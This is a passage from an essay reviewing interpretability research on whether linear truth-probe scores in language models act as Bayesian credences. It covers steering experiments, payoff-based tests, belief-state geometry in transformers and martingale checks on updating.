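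Steering can also fail when a probe succeeds. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical exam questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly in at least six of ten attempts but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, a modest improvement over the 66.7% from always guessing the more common kind. A probe that distinguished these errors from correct answers reached 81.5%.

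Liu tried 29 ways of steering with fixed directions on 1,273 test questions. None reliably improved accuracy, although 38% to 56% of answers changed in the conditions examined in detail. Removing the error direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while removing random directions had almost no effect. Liu suggests that the error direction overlaps with computation the model needs for the task.

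Although steering along these directions didn't help the model find better answers, a related correctness probe could help an observer decide which answers to trust. When Liu used the probe to discard the 40% of answers that looked least reliable, accuracy on the rest was 5.5 points higher than on the full set.

This is weaker evidence than it may seem against the claim that the signal is a credence. Lowering someone's confidence in a diagnosis doesn't tell them the right one. If the signal were a credence that the current answer is correct, changing it should affect whether the model checks, retracts or withholds that answer, but Liu's steering experiments measured whether the final answer was right.

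### Why successful steering isn't enough

A steering vector usually changes several features at once. Suppose the model's decisions depend only on $x_1$, one of the two features $x_1$ and $x_2$ that always coincided in the training data. A steering vector computed as the difference between the average activations for true and false statements contains both features. Adding it changes the decisions through $x_1$ and also raises the score of a probe that reads only $x_2$. Changing $x_2$ alone would not have affected the decisions, but the result makes it look as if the model used what the probe reads.

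A later layer can also respond to a large change along a direction even if activations hardly vary along it from one ordinary prompt to the next. Intervening along that direction can then change the model's decision, even though the direction doesn't explain any decision the model makes without intervention.

Finally, steering can move the decision threshold instead of the credence. Lowering the threshold for acting from 1/2 to 1/3 has the same effect on a single decision as raising the credence by a corresponding amount. In experiments by Villuri and colleagues, rewording the prompt alone moved the threshold.

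To learn whether a model normally uses a signal, a researcher can look at how the signal's natural variation relates to the model's choices. Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026) did this with four models and 144 simple two-player games in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*. They measured how strongly the payoffs favoured the action that game theory recommends, assuming that the opponent chooses at random. For example, if that action pays 4 or 2 and the alternative pays 3 or 1, the average payoffs are 3 and 2, so the incentive is 1. In all four models, a probe could decode which action the incentive favoured.

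Models chose the recommended action more often when the internal signal was stronger, but strong incentives in the game could have produced both. Ferraz and colleagues therefore tested whether the signal still predicted choices after controlling for the actual incentive. It did so reliably only in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5, which chose the recommended action about 5 percentage points more often when the signal was one standard deviation stronger. The base version made almost identical choices but showed no such relation.

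The same check would work for a truth probe. Among true statements that look equally easy to an outsider, the model should accept riskier bets on those with higher probe scores. The check would still show only a correlation, so it complements steering rather than replacing it.

### Varying payoffs and probe scores together

Steering a truth probe's score while varying the payoffs could settle more of these questions. Suppose the probe returns 0.50 for a statement, and the model will risk at most £1 to win £1 if the statement is true. Steering then adds 0.69 to the probe's log-odds, which doubles the odds and raises the score to 0.67. If the score is the model's credence, the model should now risk up to £2 to win £1. For a statement that starts at 0.80, the same steering should raise the limit from £4 to £8. If the limits rise but not by these amounts, the order of the scores may be meaningful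 even though the scale is wrong.

Bets against the statement would show whether steering changed the model's credence or only made it more willing to act in general. At a score of 0.50, the model should risk up to £1 to win £1 if the statement is false, and after steering it should risk no more than 50p. A model that was only more willing to bet would risk more on bets both for and against the statement. If only the credence changed, the model's limits on unrelated statements and its choices between prizes that don't depend on the statement should stay the same.

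Each existing study covers part of this. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* varies payoffs without reading activations, and *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* steers with truth labels but doesn't include payoffs. Kumaran and colleagues steered confidence and varied the instructed threshold, but in separate experiments.

The closest match is *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026), although it doesn't use truth probes. Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B played games with hidden information, including repeated two-player games with varying payoffs. Linear probes estimated the hidden facts, such as an opponent's strategy, from the models' activations, and were usually more accurate than the models' own answers when asked. Acting optimally on the probes' estimates would have improved payoffs in about 95% of games, but steering the activations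 towards particular estimates had only a weak effect on the models' actions.

Sobotka and colleagues conclude that models are bad at converting their internal beliefs into actions. But they define an internal belief as the most accurate information that a linear probe can decode, and they note that this needn't be a belief in the philosophers' sense. So the models' actions could also differ from what the probe's estimate would recommend because that estimate is the observer's, and the models acted on different credences of their own.

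The payoffs also have to make the best choice depend on the belief. In Sobotka and colleagues' example, action B pays 9.6 or 7.9 depending on what the opponent does, and action A pays 4.2 or 4.4. A player should choose B whatever it believes about the opponent, so steering that belief shouldn't change the choice. If the four payoffs are drawn independently from the same range, one action is better whatever the opponent does in half of all games. A test of whether a probe score guides decisions should therefore use payoffs that put the model close to switching actions.

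## Whether the number changes with evidence as a credence should

Changing the payoffs can change what a model should do without changing what it should believe. New evidence should change its credence too, and by a definite amount. Bayes' rule, which is conditionalization in another form, gives that amount most simply in terms of odds:

$$\frac{c(P\mid E)}{c(\text{not }P\mid E)} = \frac{c(P)}{c(\text{not }P)}\times\frac{c(E\mid P)}{c(E\mid \text{not }P)}$$

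The last fraction, called the likelihood ratio, is how many times likelier the evidence is if $P$ is true than if it is false.

Suppose a model has a credence of 0.2 that a museum is closed today, and we then add to the prompt that a neighbour says it is closed. The neighbour would say so with probability 0.9 if the museum were closed and 0.15 if it were open, so the likelihood ratio is 6. The odds rise from 0.25 to 1.5, and the credence from 0.2 to 0.6.

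If the probe's score jumps from 0.2 to 0.9 instead, the odds rise from 0.25 to 9, as if the report were 36 times more likely if the museum is closed than if it is open. The model may have overreacted. But 36 is the square of the correct factor, 6, so the model may also have updated correctly while the probe's scale doubled the change in log-odds. Offering the model bets before and after the report could help decide between these explanations.

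A score of 0.9 would be correct if two neighbours had each checked the museum independently, but not if the prompt contained the same report twice. A copy matches the original whether or not the museum is closed, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

| Text added to the prompt | Correct credence | Score that treats every supporting sentence as new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| One neighbour's report | 0.60 | 0.60 |
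| The same report pasted twice | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| The report and a paraphrase of it | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Independent reports from two neighbours | 0.90 | 0.90 |

An experiment that used only independent reports would miss the difference between the two columns.

Scores can also change when the model reasons further or when developers retrain it. Reasoning adds no evidence about the museum, although finishing a calculation can justify a new credence in its result. Retraining changes the model's weights, but nothing in the procedure sets the new credence in $P$ equal to the old credence in $P$ given $E$. Training on the same document ten times will usually have more effect than training on it once, even though the repeats add no evidence. Nutter and colleagues' results suggest that a fixed probe may also misread the retrained model. Evidence in the prompt is easier to study because the weights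 stay the same.

### Transformers trained on a known process

The clearest case of a transformer tracking correct probabilities comes from *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024). Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each step. An observer who sees only the tokens has to infer the current state.

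One of their illustrations is a process that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. Someone who starts watching at an unknown point should give each of the three positions a probability of 1/3. If the first token is a 1, it is the fixed 1 with probability 2/3 and the random bit with probability 1/3, because the random bit is 1 only half the time. If the second token is also a 1, the first must have been the fixed 1 and the second the random bit, so the third token must be a 0.

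In general, if $\eta$ is the row of probabilities for the hidden states, the observer who sees token $x$ should replace it with

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where each entry of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ is the probability of emitting $x$ while moving from one given state to another. Multiplying by $\mathbf{1}$, a column of ones, adds up the numerator's entries, so the new probabilities sum to 1. This is Bayes' rule combined with the movement between states, and $\eta'$ is the posterior, the correct set of probabilities after the evidence.

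The main experiment used a process with three hidden states and three tokens. For each sequence of tokens, the researchers calculated the exact posterior $b$ over the hidden states. They then fitted a linear regression, $b \approx Wa + c$, to predict $b$ from the transformer's 64-number activation $a$. The possible posteriors form a fractal when plotted in a triangle, and the regression recovered its shape from the activations. A regression fitted on 20% of the data worked about as well on the rest. When the researchers shuffled the posteriors among the sequences, the regression placed every activation near the centre of the triangle.

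Different posteriors can give the same prediction for the next token. In the illustration, an observer who has seen only "01" knows that a random bit comes next, while one who has seen only "10" is undecided between the fixed 0 and the fixed 1. Both should give the next token a 50% chance of being 1. Shai and colleagues tested a second process in which this happens often. Distances between the posteriors read from the transformer closely matched distances between the true posteriors ($R^2$ of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but matched distances between next-token predictions poorly (0.31). For this process, the regression needed the activations from all layers together.

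Researchers train truth probes on labels of 0 and 1 because nobody can calculate what credence a model should have in "Oslo is in Norway" after reading its training data. In these experiments the correct posterior is known, so a label can be 2/3, and it changes with each token by the amount Bayes' rule determines. The labels still come from the researchers, but in theory the model should need the posterior, because a model that discarded it would eventually make worse predictions.

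However, Shai and colleagues didn't test whether the transformers use these representations to carry out Bayesian updates. The posteriors also concern the hidden states of toy processes with three to five states, not factual propositions. Even on a toy process, a transformer's representations can depart from the exact posterior. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) derives how this happens because attention processes tokens in parallel. A departure from Bayes' rule may therefore come from the model rather than from the probe.

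### The same test in larger models

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) found similar representations in six ordinary open models, including Qwen3.5-9B, without training them on the processes. They gave each language model 20,000 letters from a hidden Markov model, such as "F Q V F Q", and fitted probes to activations from the letters after the first 15,000. Across 40 processes, 30 of them newly designed, the best layer gave an $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99.

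Balcells and colleagues also replaced the encoded posterior at the last ten positions with a different one. The model's next-token probabilities then came closer to those implied by the new posterior than to those implied by the letters it had read. This is some of the best evidence that a language model uses an internal probability. But the next-token probabilities can be calculated from the posterior with a linear formula, so the intervention may have worked only by changing the information in the posterior that this formula uses. They leave open whether the rest of the information in the posterior affects later predictions.

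A high $R^2$ can also make the model seem to track the process better than it does. The probes often did surprisingly well on activations from sequences in which each letter depended at most on the one before. They also recovered the posteriors of processes the model was not reading, and did so better than the similarity between the processes would explain. For most parameter settings the activations did contain additional information about the process being read, but a linear probe can evidently build part of a posterior from more general features.

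*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) uses text closer to ordinary language, generating documents influenced by a hidden variable with eight states. A model trained on the documents represented a noisier version of the correct posterior. A control model did not track the posterior, yet a regression on its activations predicted the current state better than chance. Likewise, a truth probe's success at telling true statements from false ones doesn't show that its scores follow the evidence.

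### Truth probes after a premise

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, examined how the text before a statement changes its truth-probe score. In one example, the question is when New York has its shortest period of daylight. The premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in its winter. The probe scores the hypothesis that the answer is "June", which the premises contradict.

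The researchers fitted some probes on hypotheses alone and others on hypotheses preceded by premises. In Llama2-7B, both kinds responded in the right direction. These are the average scores from the logistic probes on school science questions:

| | Probe fitted without premises | Probe fitted with premises |
|---|---|---|
| Supported hypothesis, premises called correct | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Supported hypothesis, premises called incorrect | 0.59 | 0.60 |
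| Contradicted hypothesis, premises called correct | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Contradicted hypothesis, premises called incorrect | 0.41 | 0.40 |

The two probes give different estimates of the strength of the evidence. If we treat each probe's average output for supported hypotheses as a single credence, calling the premises correct rather than incorrect multiplies the odds by about 2.5 on one probe and 7.7 on the other. The model and the premises are the same, although the probes read slightly different layers, so at most one of these factors can be the model's actual update.

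Irrelevant text also moved the scores. For the probe fitted without premises, random characters in place of the premises changed the scores 1.04 times as much as the real premises did, and unrelated premises changed them 0.90 times as much. For the probe fitted with premises, the figures were 0.52 and 0.58. These ratios ignore the direction of the change, so they would be high even if irrelevant text raised some scores and lowered others at random. Even so, a change in an individual score is poor evidence that the model has learned anything relevant. Part of the change may come from having any text before the hypothesis. Comparing a relevant premise with an irrelevant one of the same length, instead of with no premise, would remove some of that effect.

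The correct update is not always clear. If the prompt calls "New York is located in the northern hemisphere" incorrect, whether a model should revise its view of New York's seasons depends on whether it gives more weight to the prompt or to what it learned in training. Schouten and colleagues found that, in later layers, the instruction-tuned version of OLMo-7B was more sensitive than another version to whether the prompt affirmed or denied a premise. Instruction tuning seems to have made the model more inclined to accept claims in the prompt.

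The best evidence that the probe's output isn't just a response to wording comes from an intervention in Llama2-13B. The researchers left the text unchanged and shifted the activations for affirmed premises towards "false". Scores for hypotheses the premises supported fell by at most about 10 percentage points, and scores for hypotheses they contradicted rose. A premise's position along the truth direction therefore partly determines the position of a conclusion that depends on it. A credence in the premise should have this kind of effect, but the experiment doesn't show that the effect is the right size.

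### When context turns the truth direction

A fixed probe's output can change even if the model's confidence stays the same, because context may alter how the model represents truth. *How Context Shapes Truth* measures this effect of context in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. For each statement, the researchers prompted the model to support it and to refute it, then subtracted the activation before the false response from the activation before the true one. They computed this difference, called the truth vector, with and without a relevant passage in the prompt, and compared the two vectors' directions and lengths.

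The vectors with and without context were nearly perpendicular in early layers and became more similar in the middle layers, but on average never pointed the same way. In later layers, the angle between them stayed roughly constant or grew again, depending on the passages. Passages that contradicted what a model had learned turned the vector more than passages that agreed. Context also generally lengthened the vector, meaning it increased the separation between true and false responses.

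Suppose that, without context, a probe scores true statements +2 and false ones −2, which correspond to probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. If context rotates the truth vector by 60 degrees without changing its length, the fixed probe measures only half the separation, because the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5. The scores become +1 and −1, or probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. The model would seem less confident, although its activations separate true from false as widely as before. If the vector also doubled in length, the scores would stay at +2 and −2.

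Refitting the probe for each context would correct its direction, but the new labels would also change the scale of its scores, so the researcher could no longer attribute a difference between scores to the evidence alone. A fixed probe is better placed in the middle layers, where the directions for different contexts are most similar.

Relevant passages often had more effect than random text, but not always. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, passages that contradicted the model's knowledge turned the vector 22 degrees further than random characters did. With descriptions of companies in a legal dataset, random characters turned it about 10 degrees further than the relevant passages did. Changes in the vectors didn't consistently correlate with changes in the probabilities of "True" and "False". For any single statement, the two prompts differ both in whether the response is true and in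 whether they request support or refutation, so some of the rotation may reflect the request.

### Stated confidence after good and bad evidence

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested updating from the outside. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both now old models, questions with various passages of evidence and asked for an answer and a confidence level. These are GPT-3.5's results on science questions:

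| Passage | Average stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 67% |
| Correct explanation | 0.94 | 84% |
| Correct explanation plus some contradictory sentences | 0.95 | 85% |
| False explanation | 0.83 | 57% |
| Explanation of something else | 0.71 | 53% |
| Right answer reached by a guess or vague memory | 0.84 | 85% |

Helpful evidence raised confidence, as it should. Adding contradictory sentences to that evidence made almost no difference, and irrelevant passages lowered confidence, although their likelihood ratio should be close to 1. In a separate test on science questions, both models stated higher confidence for evidence from an authoritative source than from an anonymous one, so they were responding to more than whether the prompt contained the answer.

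But these averages don't track the model's credence in a single proposition. In the paper's example, a model asked which organelles turn food into energy answers "mitochondria" with a confidence of 0.9. After reading a false passage about chloroplasts, it answers "chloroplasts" with a confidence of 0.8. The stated confidence has fallen by only 0.1, although the model's credence in "mitochondria" may have fallen much further. A truth probe has an advantage here because a researcher can use it to score the same sentence before and after the passage.

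The last row of the table is harder to explain this way. GPT-3.5 often adopted the answer that someone in the passage had guessed, yet its average confidence hardly changed. The passage seems to have affected the choice of answer and the stated confidence differently, so it is risky to infer a credence from either one alone.

### The average of future credences

Under Bayes' rule, the credence a believer expects to have on average after seeing evidence must equal their current credence. If they expected it to rise, they should have raised it already. Researchers can test for this without knowing the strength of the evidence. In the museum example, the chance that the neighbour reports a closure is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.3. A report raises the credence from 0.2 to 0.6, and the absence of one lowers it to about 0.03. The average credence afterwards is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.03, or about 0.2,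 the same as before the evidence.

A sequence of numbers with this property is a martingale. If $c_n$ is the credence after $n$ pieces of evidence, then for any later point

$$E[c_{n+k} \mid \text{evidence so far}] = c_n$$

The average has to cover the evidence the believer expects, weighted by how likely the believer thinks it is. If a researcher supplies only passages that support true statements, rising scores don't violate the rule.

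In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by letting the model generate the sequence. They asked Llama-3.1-8B the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, keeping its earlier answers in the prompt, and recorded the probability of every option before each new answer. On commonsense questions, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers, violating the martingale property, and then settled. Putting five independently sampled answers in the prompt beforehand removed most of this drift.

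The researchers suggest that the model has a coherent belief it can't access immediately, but the early drift may come largely from the unusual request for a list of answers. Without the sampled answers, the repeated-answer method was right on only 50% of the commonsense questions, compared with 78% for direct questions. With five sampled answers, it also reached 78%.

A model's average probability can also stay stable when the model responds badly to repetition. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 0.7, samples an answer from its probabilities, and then copies that answer forever. After the first answer, the probability of A is 1 in 70% of runs and 0 in the other 30%, so the average is still 0.7. The model satisfies the martingale property even though it treats its own random choice as conclusive evidence. *From Drift to Coherence* describes the property as necessary but not sufficient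 for Bayesian inference.

The same test could work for a truth probe. A researcher could let the model write many continuations of a prompt and check whether the average score afterwards equals the score before. Individual scores may still change considerably, because reasoning can lead to different conclusions. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, probability judgments generally predicted decisions better when both followed the same passage of reasoning than when they followed different passages on the same case. The passages seem to change something that both the judgments and the decisions depend on, as a change in credence would.

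### Whether norms of revision apply to models

A model that updates badly may be irrational, or it may be what Hofweber and colleagues call arational, meaning that standards of rationality don't apply to it. They give a toaster as an example. They argue that people should have coherent beliefs because people learn about a coherent world. A model trained only to predict text learns from sources that contradict each other, so an incoherent model may be doing exactly what it was trained to do. Training a model for truthfulness can make norms of coherence apply to it. Their argument is mainly about beliefs held at one time, but it extends naturally to revision, since a model can't be at fault for ignoring evidence about the world if nothing about it aims at truth.

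They also connect the strength of a belief to how hard it is to give up when new evidence comes in. But resistance also depends on the weight of the evidence behind a credence, so the same credence is harder to shift for the well-tested coin than for the untested one.

Researchers can test a score against Bayes' rule even if the model isn't obliged to follow it. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* uses formal coherence as a reference for measuring a model, without assuming that the model is an agent with a unified set of probabilities. On that approach, a score that ignores likelihood ratios is a worse candidate for a credence, though it isn't irrational.

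The harder problem is that a text predictor can update correctly on a question other than whether a statement is true. If a passage states three times that the museum is closed, the repetition is poor evidence about the museum but good evidence that the rest of the passage will treat it as closed. In Shai and colleagues' experiments, too, the transformer's probabilities were about the process that generated the text. A truth probe whose score rises with repetition may therefore be measuring a correctly updated probability that the text treats the museum as closed, rather than the probability that it is closed.

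A researcher could separate a credence about the museum from a prediction about the text by changing the prompt so that the passage is no longer evidence about the real museum. The prompt might introduce the passage as a short story, or attribute it to a brochure for a different museum with the same name. Repeating the claim that the museum is closed should then still raise the probability that the passage continues to mention the closure, but a credence about the real museum should stay at 0.2.
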